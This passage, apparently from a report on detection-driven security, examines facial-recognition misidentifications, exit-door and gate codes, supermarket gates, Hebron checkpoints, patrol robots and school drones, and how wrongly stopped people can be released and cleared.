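New evidence supports a match only if it would probably have been different for an innocent lookalike. Evidence of location usually meets this test, but a line-up often doesn't. For example, a guilty person's phone might have a 50% chance of appearing in records from near the scene, while the phone of an innocent person who lives 300 miles away might have a 0.1% chance. Finding the suspect's phone in those records would then multiply the odds of guilt by 500, compared with 1.5 for the lookalike line-up.

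The checks below follow from the cases above. Some need a warrant of their own, and none is conclusive in every case.

| Check | What the investigator should do | Where it could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | Use the original file, and confirm that the picture shows the culprit and that the face is clear enough to search | Dillon, Lipps |
| Location | Look for payments, phone records or plate readings that place the person near the scene | Dillon, Lipps |
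| Alibi | Ask where the person was, then check with an employer, a bank or someone else with records | Richardson, Osorio |
| Independent witness or physical evidence | Find a witness who knows the culprit and hasn't seen the match, or compare fingerprints or DNA | Lipps |
| Disclosure to the judge | Explain how the search produced the name, include the picture, score and other candidates, and report anything that points to innocence | Dillon, Osorio |

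Disclosure is harder when several people have relayed the result. Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland. A bank investigator had emailed the culprit's picture to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search and sent back her name. Yu and Wessler report that the bank told one county's police about the software, but told two others only that someone had "recognized" her. An officer who receives a name should therefore ask who identified the person and how, and shouldn't seek a warrant until someone can answer.

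The judge also needs to know about the other possible matches. In Cleveland, police told a judge that an intelligence centre had identified a man named Tolbert as a murder suspect. The computer search had returned eight photographs, and only two were of Tolbert, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*.

Sometimes police can't finish these checks before an arrest, for example if they believe the suspect is about to hurt someone. They still need lawful grounds, and they should complete the checks within a day or so of the arrest. The jail should notify the detective as soon as the person arrives, and a supervisor should ask the next morning whether anyone has checked the alibi.

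## Designing doors and gates that let people out

A lock connected to a detector holds someone at once, often before any human check, so the designer has to plan in advance how that person will get out. Building and fire codes are useful here because they already limit how far an owner may lock an exit for security.

### How electric locks hold and release

A magnetic lock consists of an electromagnet on the door frame and a steel plate on the door. While current flows, the magnet grips the plate too firmly for anyone to push the door open. This lock is called fail-safe because it unlocks if the power fails.

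An electric strike replaces the part of the door frame that catches an ordinary latch. A card reader or a guard's button releases the strike. A fail-secure strike stays locked from outside when the power fails, but the inside handle should still pull the latch back mechanically, so people can walk out. Fire doors have to stay latched to hold back smoke and flames, and a fail-safe strike would not meet that requirement, according to iDigHardware (2023), a website on door codes whose author works for a lock maker.

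A magnetic lock has no latch for a handle to pull back, so nobody can leave until something cuts the current. If the computer that controls the lock freezes with the current on, even a fail-safe door stays locked. OSHA (2003), the American workplace safety regulator, quotes a rule requiring a button marked "PUSH TO EXIT" that cuts the power directly, without going through the control electronics. After someone presses it, the door must stay unlocked for at least 30 seconds. A sensor must also unlock the door when someone approaches from inside.

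British guidance is stricter for public buildings. Under NIFRS's *Door Release Mechanisms* (2025), advice from Northern Ireland's fire service, electronically locked exits in shops and schools must release on any fault that could stop them opening in a fire. The service may also refuse to accept electronic locks there at all. The drawback of releasing on any such fault is that a minor one can unlock the building. NIFRS accepts a less strict setting for some care homes, where residents with dementia could wander out and come to harm. Preventing the loss of some stock from a shop is a much weaker reason to allow that setting.

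### Free exit and delayed exit

Most American rules come from two sets of model codes, which states and cities adopt and amend. Both generally require exit doors to open with one movement and without a key, a tool or special knowledge. ICC's *2021 IBC Commentary* (2022), the official guide to one of them, gives combination locks and hidden releases as examples of devices that require special knowledge. A gate that opens only if you know which employee has the switch comes close to requiring it too.

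The codes make an exception for delayed exit locks, which shops use against thieves. iDigHardware's *Delayed egress locks* (2026) explains how they must work. When someone pushes the door for up to three seconds, an alarm sounds and a timer starts. After 15 seconds, or 30 if the local authority approves, the door unlocks. A sign must tell people to push until the alarm sounds and state how long they will wait. If the sprinklers or fire detectors go off, or the power fails, the door must unlock immediately.

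The building code calls this an "irreversible process", as iDigHardware's *Rearming a delayed egress lock* (2022) notes. Once the door has released, staff have to reset the delay by hand, which gives them a reason to go and see what happened. Local versions of the code differ in the details. In Minnesota, one second of pushing starts the timer, according to the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Section 1010 Doors, Gates and Turnstiles*.

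The time limit is 15 seconds however strongly the shop suspects the person, even if the detector reports 99% confidence.

### When a weapon alert locks the doors

If a school's gun detector automatically locks the outside doors when it raises an alert, the effect depends on whether the locks stop people only from entering or also from leaving.

| Situation | Locked against entry only | Locked against exit as well |
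|---|---|---|
| The attacker is outside | He has to break in | He has to break in, and nobody can escape if he does |
| The attacker is inside | People near an exit can run; police need a key | Everyone is shut in with him; police need a key |
| Pupils are outside | They are shut out, perhaps with the attacker | The same |
| The alert is false | Visitors and late pupils wait | The whole school is held |

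Locking the exits might stop a frightened pupil from running towards a gunman in the car park, but a loudspeaker announcement could do that too. It might also stop the attacker from getting away, but that would be bad while he is among children. Nearly all gun alerts are false alarms, so the case in the last row will also be by far the most common.

Building codes also support the principle that a weapon alert should not lock people in. Since 2018, the International Building Code has let schools fit locks that keep intruders out of classrooms only if people inside can still leave in the normal way and someone outside can unlock the door with a key or other approved means.

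Some schools may already have doors that make it hard to leave. A reader of the website iDigHardware described a high school with magnetic locks on every outside door. The locks released if the fire alarm went off or the power failed. Otherwise, people needed a key or card to get out, and only a few doors had a key switch or card reader inside. The account is unverified, but if it is accurate, a pupil without a key or card might have to set off the fire alarm to escape a gunman.

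Locking doors against entry also leaves some people in danger. When classroom doors lock, a pupil coming back from the toilets is shut in the corridor with the attacker. A teacher can open the door from inside, but has to judge from a knock who is there. Pupils on a playing field need a way in too, so staff outdoors should carry keys or cards that work during a lockdown. Those staff should also have a plan for leading pupils away from the building instead of into it.

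A fire alarm during a lockdown adds to the danger because it prompts people to leave their rooms. Gunfire set off the alarm at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, and students came out into the corridors. In Jonesboro, Arkansas, in 1998, a boy pulled the alarm so that he and another boy could shoot at people as they left the school.

An alarm that releases magnetic locks unlocks the outside doors in both directions, so it can also let an attacker in. A fail-secure latch with an inside handle avoids this, because the door stays locked from outside and people inside can always leave. The problem is harder to avoid with stair doors. A draft revision by the NFPA (2024), which publishes the other set of American codes, has the fire alarm unlock stair doors in taller buildings so that people fleeing smoke can get back onto another floor, but an attacker on the stairs could use the same doors.

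A school's weapon alert should not block the fire release, because the fire may be real and the attacker may have started it. Staff should instead look at the cameras and tell people over the loudspeakers whether to leave or stay where they are.

### Australian supermarket gates

Australian supermarkets have put gates at self-checkout exits to stop people leaving without paying. The New Daily described a Woolworths trial that began in Fairfield, New South Wales, in 2023. Ceiling sensors detect each person who comes in and assign them a digital ID. If that person pays, the gate opens as they approach, and the system deletes the ID when they leave. Woolworths said the sensors didn't use cameras or save personal information, but *The secret sauce of Coles’ and Woolworths’ profits* (Kelly, 2024) describes ceiling cameras that assign the IDs.

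Like airport eGates, these gates open only when the system finds a match, here between a shopper and a payment. If the system loses track of someone behind a trolley, or confuses two customers who cross paths, it holds a person who has paid. It also holds anyone who bought nothing.

Kelly reports that some customers said they were "trapped" despite paying. A shopper at the Woden branch of the supermarket chain Coles described finding the gate locked after he had paid for a large family shop, in a reader comment under *'It's quite a triggering experience'* (Rowley, 2025), an opinion piece about the chain's gates. He said he waited about two minutes, then shouted to an employee who was chatting on the other side of the store. An American delayed exit door would have let him out after 15 seconds, or 30 at most. If a customer reaches the gate every 15 seconds, a two-minute hold leaves about eight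 more people waiting.

Rowley also spoke to Annette, who has complex post-traumatic stress disorder. She had gone in for a cold Coke, found only warm ones and tried to leave. The gate stayed shut while other customers looked at her. A parent told Rowley that their son, who has sensory difficulties, had learned to scan, pay and get out of people's way. The parent said that a gate he wasn't allowed to touch undid that teaching.

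Coles replied that the gates open automatically after a purchase and that staff can open them for people who were just browsing. Staff can do this only when someone is watching the gate. Another commenter claimed that staff, not AI, controlled the gates at the Hornsby branch, and that queues of paying customers built up when the staff were busy. Kelly argues that the chains want to make self-checkouts more secure without hiring more people. If so, the employee who opens the gate will often be busy.

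Other complaints are that the gates close on people or are too narrow. An anonymous wheelchair user told OverSixty that a Coles gate was wide open when their son went through, then shut on the user's arms and wheelchair. The user was not injured. On social media, a parent said a gate had "snapped shut" on a pram. A forum member quoted in Seniors Discount Club's *Coles' new 'Smart Gates' allegedly crush shopper* said her mobility scooter was wider than the gates, so staff had to let her out every time. None of these accounts has independent confirmation, but the scooter complaint would be easy to check by measuring the scooter and the gates.

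Coles told Rowley that it had carried out extensive reviews and that the gates met all the requirements of Australian disability discrimination law. But a gate can meet width requirements and still close too soon on someone who moves slowly. When Woolworths tried an entrance in Melbourne where shoppers had to push through ten white batons, it said that anyone who couldn't use it should tell a team member and use another entrance, according to Inside Retail's *How stores fighting thieves risk putting off shoppers with disabilities and kids*. But a blind customer would have to find that team member first. The article, written by two disabled researchers, recommends that retailers design such barriers with disabled people from the start.

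Theft is a serious problem for the shops, with more than 268,000 retail thefts recorded in Australia in 2024. But in their statements, the companies don't say how much theft the gates prevent or how many paying customers they stop. Some commenters said they had jumped over the gates or dragged them open, and a determined thief could do the same. The gates may therefore be most effective at stopping people who are too polite, anxious or frail to force them.

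Coles and Woolworths have also been testing facial recognition, according to bay 93.9's *Smile! Coles & Woolies Are Testing Facial Recognition* (2026). If they connected it to the gates, a false match could hold a customer who had paid. A long hold with no other way out could amount to false imprisonment.

### The pass that nobody could reactivate

An override has to stop the automated process behind a lockout as well as open the door. The BBC's *The man who was fired by a machine* (2018) gives Ibrahim Diallo's account of being locked out of his job in a Los Angeles skyscraper. When his entry pass stopped working one morning, a security guard let him in and his manager promised him a new pass. But the company's computers had already listed him as a former employee. He lost access to one system after another, and the next day two people arrived to escort him out of the building.

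In an extract that Tesio reproduced in *The Machine Fired Me*, Diallo wrote that his director was furious and demanded to know who was sending the emails. Nobody was sending them. A manager who had been laid off had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new system, and each automatic order triggered the next. Diallo said a pass could not be reactivated after the order to disable it. His bosses took three weeks to find the cause, and he lost three weeks' pay. He went back, found that his colleagues had become distant, and left for another job.

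The Conversation's *This man was fired by a computer* argues that the trouble came from a lack of AI, because the systems followed fixed rules without understanding the situation. This is a fair correction to the headlines, and more intelligent software might have flagged the order to remove a man eight months into a three-year contract. But he would still have needed a person with the power to reverse it. When the guard overrode the door on the first morning, it made no difference because the record controlling the door stayed the same. Someone on duty must be able to suspend that record and every order that follows from it.

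### The checkpoints in Hebron

Some people have to pass through a gate to get home. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes a facial recognition system called Red Wolf at Israeli military checkpoints in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. At one, Checkpoint 56, researchers counted two turnstiles and at least 24 cameras. Many Palestinians who live beyond the checkpoint rely on it to reach work, school, shops and healthcare.

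Much of the evidence comes from Breaking the Silence, an organisation of former Israeli soldiers. According to testimony it collected, cameras photograph each person who enters and a computer compares the face with military records. If the person may pass, the soldier sees a green signal, sometimes before asking for documents. Soldiers match unknown faces to identity cards until the system can recognise them, and one battalion held a competition to add the most names. The people photographed are not asked for consent.

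People the system recognises can get through faster, and two residents said they had passed without showing documents. But a person it doesn't recognise may be refused. In Amnesty International's *Israel using previously unreported facial recognition system*, a resident named Eyad said soldiers can tell you that "your name is not in the database" and stop you from reaching your own house. As with the supermarket gates, the person stopped may have done nothing except fail to match a record, though a shopper can go to another supermarket.

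It is uncertain how much the computer decides. Three soldiers described the system, but the five residents who spoke of automatic decisions only suspected that it made them. Amnesty says only that passage "could" be decided without human intervention. Amnesty chose not to approach Israeli officials during the research, and Israel had not answered Amnesty's letter by publication. The army later said that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations", according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*.

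Amnesty wants Israel to stop using the technology on Palestinians altogether. It objects both to errors and to the unequal rule that makes Palestinians the only residents of the area who must use these checkpoints, while Israeli settlers use other roads. A better turnstile would leave that rule in place, and a faster match would only make it quicker to enforce.

### A specification for doors and gates

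A buyer could put the following terms in the contract for any door or gate that a detector controls. Many of the figures come from American codes, and local law may require more.

1. Put a manual release within reach. It should be 40 to 48 inches (102 to 122 cm) above the floor, within five feet (1.5 m) of the door and clearly marked. It should cut the power to the lock directly and keep the door open for at least 30 seconds.
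2. Release on any fault. This includes a power cut, a dead sensor and a lost connection to the server, as well as a fire alarm. An outside door that also has to keep intruders out should have a fail-secure latch with a handle inside. The Northern Irish fire service expects weekly tests and a service every six months, and the tests should include unplugging the detector.
3. Make the gate wide and slow enough. iDigHardware (2022) gives 32 inches (81 cm) as the usual minimum for an accessible gate, or 36 inches (91 cm) if the passage is more than 24 inches deep. Some scooters need more. The gate should never close while anyone is in the gap, and a light push should open it. New York City's limit for pushing open some automatic turnstiles is 13 pounds of force, according to American Legal Publishing, which is roughly the weight of a 6-kilogram bag.
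4. Provide a staffed alternative. An employee should be able to see the gate whenever the building is open, and have the authority to let people out without asking for a receipt. If nobody is free to do this, the gate should stay open.
5. Limit every hold to 15 seconds from the person's first attempt to leave. The gate should then open whatever the detector's score, and no one should be able to restart the clock. Some thieves will wait and walk out, but staff will have had an alarm and a chance to see who it was. If they have lawful grounds to hold someone for longer, a person should do it and explain why.
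6. Log each override. Record the time, how long the person waited, who opened the gate and why, but not the person's name. If most of the people released had paid, the shop should leave the gate open until the supplier has fixed it.

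## Limiting what robots and drones may do to people

A gate restricts only people who try to pass it, but a patrol robot or drone can go wherever a person is. Most of these machines only watch and report. Some also give warnings, any heavy one can block a path, and a few carry equipment for using force. A buyer should find out who decides on each action and how much of the scene that person can see.

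| Action | Example | Who decides | Distance and view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe and report | Knightscope's K5 robot in a New York subway station | A police officer | Beside the robot, with a full view |
| Warn | Traffic robots in Hangzhou, China | Software gives the warning, and human officers handle enforcement | The software has only the robot's sensors |
| Block a path | Any heavy robot that stops in a doorway | Whoever planned its route, perhaps days earlier | Possibly nobody is watching |
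| Apply force | Campus Guardian Angel drones in American schools | A remote pilot | Up to about 1,000 miles away, with the drones' cameras and a 3D map |

### Robots that watch

The Californian company Knightscope leases out the K5, a wheeled patrol robot with cameras, laser and sonar sensors and a microphone. In July 2016 a 300-pound K5 and a 16-month-old boy, Harwin Cheng, collided at a shopping centre in Palo Alto. His mother said the robot hit his head, knocked him face down and kept moving. He had a swollen foot and a scraped leg. Knightscope said that the robot had veered to avoid him, that he had run backwards into it, and that it had then stopped, according to Crowe (2016), in *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall [Updated]*.

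The company added, presumably as evidence that the robot had not driven over the boy, that the robot's sensors had registered no vibration and its motors had not cut out, as they would on meeting an obstacle. But both sides agree that the robot and the boy touched, so a very heavy machine had bumped into a toddler without detecting the contact.

Knightscope also cited more than 35,000 hours of operation without a reported incident, although the boy's parents said a guard had told them that another child had been injured. One injury in 35,000 hours is consistent with a true rate as high as one in 6,300 hours, or more than one a year for a robot that patrols day and night.

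New York police tried a K5 at Times Square subway station in autumn 2023, between midnight and 6 a.m. Under the terms in the City of New York's *Transcript* of the launch, an officer accompanied the robot at all times, it stayed off the platforms, and it used no facial recognition. Anyone could press a button on it to reach a live person. Mayor Eric Adams praised the price of $9 an hour. When a reporter pointed out that the officers cost more, he replied that they would be there only during the pilot. Sommerfeldt reported in the New York Daily News that the pilot ended that December and that two months later the robot was in storage, although the city still had a contract for it.

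404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* counted at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. The count relied on news articles and contract holders, so it may have missed some private sites. Dublin, Ohio, stopped its trial in May 2026, after a K5-style patrol of a downtown park had identified no crimes in almost ten months. A quiet park gives a robot little to find, so this is weak evidence about what the robot can detect, but the city got little for its money. At San Antonio's airport, a Knightscope robot struggled to navigate and responded poorly to door alarms.

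Knightscope has since bought a company that employs human guards and now combines them with its robots, according to *Knightscope Details K7 Rollout Plans, Security Integration Challenges* (Bosch, 2026). Knightscope's chief executive, Li (2026), describes seven levels of response in *Meet the Autonomous Security Force*. Robots and software detect events, dismiss routine ones and can issue warnings without a person. A human analyst verifies whatever they pass on, and only guards and police respond physically. This division of work is sensible, but nobody will discover a real threat that the software dismissed unless someone checks a sample of the dismissals.

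Knightscope reported revenue of $8.7 million for the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times that of a year earlier, and a loss of $11.8 million. Knightscope (2026) announced on 2 December that it would cut its operating cash costs by about $24 million a year. A buyer should ask who would answer calls from the robot's help button if the supplier ran out of money.

### Robots that warn or get in the way

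*China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (Popa, 2026) reports that Hangzhou put 15 humanoid robots on traffic duty in May 2026. The robots are 1.88 metres tall, move on wheels and can politely warn e-bike riders who aren't wearing helmets. They have no guns and no power to arrest anyone, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026).

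A mistaken warning usually does little harm, because people can ignore it. In Tempe, Arizona, a patrol robot ordered an onlooker to "leave the premises", and a video of him outwitting it went viral, 404 Media reported. Guards shouldn't assume that someone who doesn't obey a robot has bad intent, because the person may not have heard the order or may have thought it was a joke.

A robot can block someone's way without any special equipment. The K5 robot used in New York weighed 420 pounds, so if it broke down in a narrow doorway, a wheelchair user might be unable to get past. If that doorway were the only exit, the robot would confine people much as a guard would. The operator should keep patrol routes away from exits and make sure that staff on site can move a stopped robot.

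### Robots advertised as able to arrest people

The Chinese company Logon Technology makes the RT-G, a 125-kilogram sphere about 60 centimetres across that rolls at up to 35 km/h. It carries a net gun, tear gas and sonic devices. heise online's *Fighting crime* describes a robot that recognises wanted people by their faces, then either informs officers or makes the arrest itself.

The evidence for such arrests is thin. Police have tried the robot on the streets alongside human officers. eWeek's *China Tests Autonomous ‘Spherical’ Robot Police Unit in Cities* (2026) traces the recent publicity to videos from 2024 and describes footage of the robot chasing suspects and knocking them down. Neither article names anyone the robot caught, gives a date or a charge, or explains who was controlling it during the chases. eWeek concludes that the RT-G is "not proof that autonomous enforcement is ready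 for everyday deployment".

The police robots that Chinese companies showed in 2026 provide no better evidence. In August, several companies presented humanoid and four-legged machines for security and military work at a robot conference in Beijing (People's Daily Online, *Chinese firms showcase robots' potential in aviation, security and military applications*, 2026). The OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026), an AI-generated summary, mentions riot control but describes no use on a real crowd. The exhibits at a police technology fair in September included a robot dog that detects toxic gas and a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot (Zhao, *Robotic dog plays officer*, 2026).

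There seems to be no reliable public report of a security robot restraining a suspect without a human decision. Police have used a robot to kill, but a person controlled it. In Dallas in 2016, police detonated explosives on a remotely operated bomb-disposal robot to kill a gunman who had shot dead five officers.

### Drones against school shooters

Some American schools have installed machines that can use force on people. Mithril Defense, a startup in Austin, Texas, runs Campus Guardian Angel, a service that uses drones against school shooters. Florida was the first state to fund and test such drones inside school buildings, according to *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* (LaGrone, 2026).

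*Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reported that Florida and Georgia had each approved about $550,000 for drones at a small number of schools, and that eight schools had agreed to take part by May. By July at least nine had, according to ABC11's *Some schools installing pepper-spraying drones to help stop active school shooters* (2026). CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026) added Colorado to the list of states. The first school was Deltona High School in Florida, which has 1,700 students and planned to install 39 drones. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reported that they were in place by October.

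The drones are about the size of a pizza and wait in boxes around the school. When a staff member presses an emergency button, pilots in Austin take control. A camera with gun detection software can also trigger a launch, according to DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal investigation. The pilots send the drones in waves of three at 30 to 50 mph, steering with the drones' cameras and a 3D model of the building. They aim to reach the attacker within 15 seconds. The drones can then distract him with sirens and strobe lights, spray him with pepper gel or ram him. Stopping him would take about a minute, according to Von Quednow's *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting* (2026).

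Even at 30 mph a drone covers 200 metres in 15 seconds, so knowing where to send it is probably harder than flying it there. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that several teachers often press their buttons at once and that the gunman may have moved by the time anyone works out where he is. Mithril's chief executive, Justin Marston, said its team can talk directly to the teachers who raise the alarm.

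The drones also can't fly through closed doors. They can break windows, unless the glass has a protective film. In a lockdown, teachers shut and lock every classroom door they can, so the drones may be able to patrol the corridors but not reach a gunman who has shut himself in with a class.

The public tests have been demonstrations, some with mannequins, and the pilots also practise in real and simulated buildings. As of May, nobody had used the drones in a real shooting. Hitting a mannequin is weak evidence that a drone could stop an attacker, who might run, shoot at the drone or stand among children.

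Mithril estimates the cost at about $8 per child per month, which would be around $163,000 a year at Deltona once the grant ends. Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, argued that schools could spend such money on mental health services instead.

Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, quoted by DroneXL, objects more broadly because he expects people to overuse force when they can apply it remotely and at no risk to themselves. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, dropped a plan for Taser-armed drones in schools as nine of the 12 members of its ethics board resigned.

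DroneXL answers that the drones are not autonomous weapons, because "a human pilot makes every force decision". This matches how Mithril runs the service, and it is a safeguard, since a pilot who sees that a boy is holding a clarinet can turn back. But Stanley worries about what people will do with such a tool, and having a human pilot doesn't address that. The pilots also reserve the right to act independently during an attack, although Marston said they defer to the police in most cases. Mithril acknowledges that students could be hurt by accident. It is unclear whether the American aviation regulator has authority over indoor flights, so the company sets its own standards for its pilots.

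### What robot safety standards leave out

Robot safety standards mostly treat contact with a person as an accident. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for factory robots that work beside people, limits how hard a robot may press on each part of the body, based on when adults start to feel pain. The limit for the chest is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, or twice that for a brief knock. Other rules require a robot to slow down or stop as someone approaches. An emergency stop, usually a red button on a yellow background, must override the other controls, and resetting it must not restart the machine.

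Another standard, ISO 13482, covers robots that help people in daily life. Its 2014 edition excludes flying robots, robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, and robots for military or police use. The school drones and the RT-G therefore fall outside it.

Speed is the main reason a fast machine is dangerous. A moving object's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed:

E = ½mv²

A 300-pound K5 moving at 1 mph has about 14 joules of kinetic energy, and the RT-G at full speed has about 5,900. A drone weighing one kilogram (an assumed figure) has about 250 joules at 50 mph. If it stopped over five centimetres against someone's chest, the average force would be 5,000 newtons, about 18 times the factory limit for a brief knock.

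A drone that kept to the factory limit could hardly ram anyone hard enough to stop them. How much a machine may hurt someone on purpose depends on the law on reasonable force, not on a standard for preventing accidents. That law generally lets anyone defend others from a deadly attack. After a false alarm, a court would probably ask whether the pilot had good reason to believe the attack was real.

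### Where to set the limits

No machine should use force on a classifier's output alone. The school with 200 cameras in the earlier example had 36 false gun alarms a year, so automatic spraying would mean 36 attacks a year on people holding phones or umbrellas. An alert can justify sending a drone to look, if the drone flies slowly and keeps its distance. Before using force, the pilot should see the weapon on live video and have separate evidence of an attack, such as gunshots or a teacher's call. The armed man in the corridor could still be a plain-clothes police officer, so the pilot also needs an open line to the police on the scene.

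The speed limit should depend on how far ahead the pilot can see. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the drone starts to brake and *a* its rate of braking, then:

stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

Suppose the video link and the pilot's reactions together take half a second, and the drone brakes at 10 metres per second squared. At 50 mph it needs about 36 metres to stop. If the pilot can see only 10 metres of clear corridor, the drone can fly no faster than 10 metres per second (22 mph) and still stop in that distance. Slower flight makes the 15-second target harder to meet, but it reduces the risk of hitting students who come round a corner while running from a gunman.

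If the connection fails, the machine should never continue its last command. A wheeled robot should stop. A drone should brake, land and disable its sprayer, but it should not cut its power in mid-flight, because it would fall.

A patrol robot also needs a stop button that people can see and reach from a wheelchair. Pranksters will press it, but little is lost if a robot that only watches is off for a minute until someone restarts it. Nobody can reach a button on a flying drone, so the school office and the police commander should each have a control that grounds all the drones. The police should be able to launch them again in case the attacker gets into the office and grounds them.

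Bystanders also need a way to reach the operator. The help button on New York's K5 is a good model for patrol robots. The school drones have two-way audio, but a pilot may not hear a teacher over the sirens, so the sirens should stop when the audio channel opens. Each machine should also display its own number and the operator's phone number in large print, so that the parents of an injured child can identify the machine, as Knightscope could when it identified the robot in Palo Alto as machine number 13.

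## Releasing and clearing people stopped by mistake

An operator that stops the wrong person has to let them go, tell them what happened and correct every record that could get them stopped again. Correcting the records is usually the hardest, because other shops or police forces may already have copies, and someone who only looks like a listed person has no entry of their own to delete.

### Finding out what went wrong

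In February 2026, staff at a Home Bargains in Chester told Ian Clayton, a 67-year-old retired health and safety professional, to put everything down and leave. According to SmarterArticles, he rang the number on the Facewatch poster and got a recorded message saying the company didn't take calls. *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech* (Carroll, 2026) reports that his emails also went unanswered. He learned why he had been told to leave only through a subject access request, which is a request for the data an organisation holds about someone.

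Donaldson (2026) reports in *Pensioner kicked out of shop after facial recognition technology wrongly identified him* that Facewatch sent Clayton a photograph and accused him of hiding goods in a bag and stealing them. After a review, it told him that he should not have been on the system and deleted his details. The company said it had acted promptly once someone brought the matter to its attention. It finished by 23 February, which is fast for a data request, but Clayton had struggled to bring the matter to anyone's attention.

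An access request to the supplier helps less when staff have approached the wrong customer, because the supplier may have no record of that person. On 7 November 2026 guards escorted Monia Indge, a 58-year-old former teacher with terminal cancer, out of a Sainsbury's in Bromley. Staff told her she was banned for life but not why, according to Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026). They directed her to a QR code on a poster, which led to Facewatch's website, but the mistake was the shop's. An employee had confused her with someone else the system had flagged. Sainsbury's took ten days to apologise and offer her a £150 voucher.

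Two weeks earlier, staff at the Canada Water branch had asked Oleh Sinkevych to leave and refused to explain why. Facewatch said its system had flagged the right people in both cases, but accepted that it shares responsibility for making sure the human check works. Shared responsibility helps the customer only if either company will deal with the whole complaint.

Even a short explanation of why someone was stopped can expose a mistake. TechRadar reported that staff at a Budgens told one woman she had stolen "loads of meat" the week before, although she hadn't been there for months. With a date and a list of goods, a manager could have checked the footage while she waited.

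Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, described three mistakes as "extremely rare" among more than 500,000 alerts a year, according to Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems*, but those were only the cases The Guardian had asked about. By June 2025 more than 35 people had contacted Big Brother Watch after being wrongly flagged, according to the group's *Woman falsely accused of theft in a Home Bargains store* (2025). One of them, Danielle Horan, told Saatchi and Quinn that she had cleared her name only by sending "email after email, all day, for days". The number of complaints is a poor measure of the number of errors when complaining takes that much persistence.

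### Copies that outlast the correction

A Jacksonville sheriff's deputy wrongly arrested a 38-year-old father after a child-sex sting. Payne (2026) links the case to faulty use of facial recognition in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. Payne and Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops*, both call the man "Nick". The case cost him $45,000, and a court temporarily separated him from his daughter. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but a police report survived, and anyone who finds it may see the accusation without learning that he was innocent.

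Good Morning America reported that Robert Dillon, the Florida crab fisherman, needed nearly a year to get his wrongful arrest removed from his record, even with the ACLU's help.

A wrongful arrest can also make another one more likely. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Thames Valley Police held Alvi Choudhury for nearly ten hours over a burglary in a city he had never visited, after software confused him with another man. British police normally photograph the people they arrest, and the national face search looks through those photographs. An innocent person whose picture stays on file can therefore come up as a match in any later search. In England and Wales, people without a conviction can ask the police to delete their custody photographs, and the police should normally agree. But many people don't know they can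 ask, so the force should delete the picture when it clears someone, without waiting for a request.

Shop records are starting to spread in a similar way. In October 2026 Facewatch began testing a platform that compiles incident reports, footage and witness statements into case files for the police. SmarterArticles reported that the company declined to say which forces accept them. If one of those files contains a false accusation, deleting the watchlist entry won't remove the accusation from the file. The operator needs a log of everyone who received the report, including any guard who printed the picture for the staff room.

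If the operator deletes everything, an employee could report the same innocent customer again from the same footage. The operator can prevent this without keeping the customer's face on file by marking the incident number as void and rejecting any new entry for the same shop, date and time unless a reviewer approves it.

### When the system will match the same person again

Ruth, the shopper who looks like a thief, will keep triggering alerts for as long as the thief's entry stays on the list. Suppose staff wrongly accept the match a quarter of the time, as volunteers did in Howard's experiment when a label told them that two faces were the same. If each check is independent, the chance that someone throws her out at least once in ten visits is:

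1 − 0.75^10 = 94%

Staff at her local shop would soon get to know her, but the thief's entry also goes to shops where nobody does.

One solution is to store Ruth's face as an exception. If she scores 0.66 against the thief's picture, just above the alert threshold of 0.64, but 0.78 against her own, the software cancels the alert because her own picture is the better match. This would work for most lookalikes but not for identical twins, and a poor picture of Ruth could cause the software to cancel alerts for the thief too.

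It also means the shop keeps the face of a woman who has done nothing wrong, and might later use it for something else. Ruth may find this acceptable if it lets her buy milk in peace. Clayton probably wouldn't, since he told the BBC that he resented "having my face on a system that I can't even have removed".

The shop could instead raise the threshold for the thief's entry alone, say to 0.70. Ruth would no longer trigger it and the shop would not need to store her face, but the software would miss the thief more often. That is acceptable for someone who stole spirits, but not for someone who stabbed a cashier. For a dangerous person, the shop could look for a sharper picture of them, or offer Ruth an exception that it stores separately and deletes when the dangerous person's entry expires. The New Zealand regulator suggests adding a note about the lookalike to the listed person's record,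 which avoids storing another face but relies on staff reading the note.

### Rights to data, correction and an explanation

In Britain an organisation normally has a month to answer an access request, or up to three if the request is complex. *Biometrics* (2026), advice from CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, suggests writing down the date, the store and what staff said. These details help the shop find the right footage before it is deleted.

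People can also have false data corrected. While the organisation checks the data's accuracy, they can ask it to stop using the data, but it may refuse if it needs the data to protect someone else. It must pass any correction on to everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. When two companies are jointly responsible for the data, a person can exercise these rights against either. Byron Long's complaint to the regulator describes Facewatch and its retail client as jointly responsible. The text of the complaint that Nation.Cymru published names the retailer as Home Bargains, but the shop was B&M.

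Since June 2026, British organisations have also had to provide a direct way to complain and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days, which is a long wait for someone who can't enter the nearest supermarket. If the organisation doesn't resolve the problem, the person can go to the ICO, as Sinkevych did.

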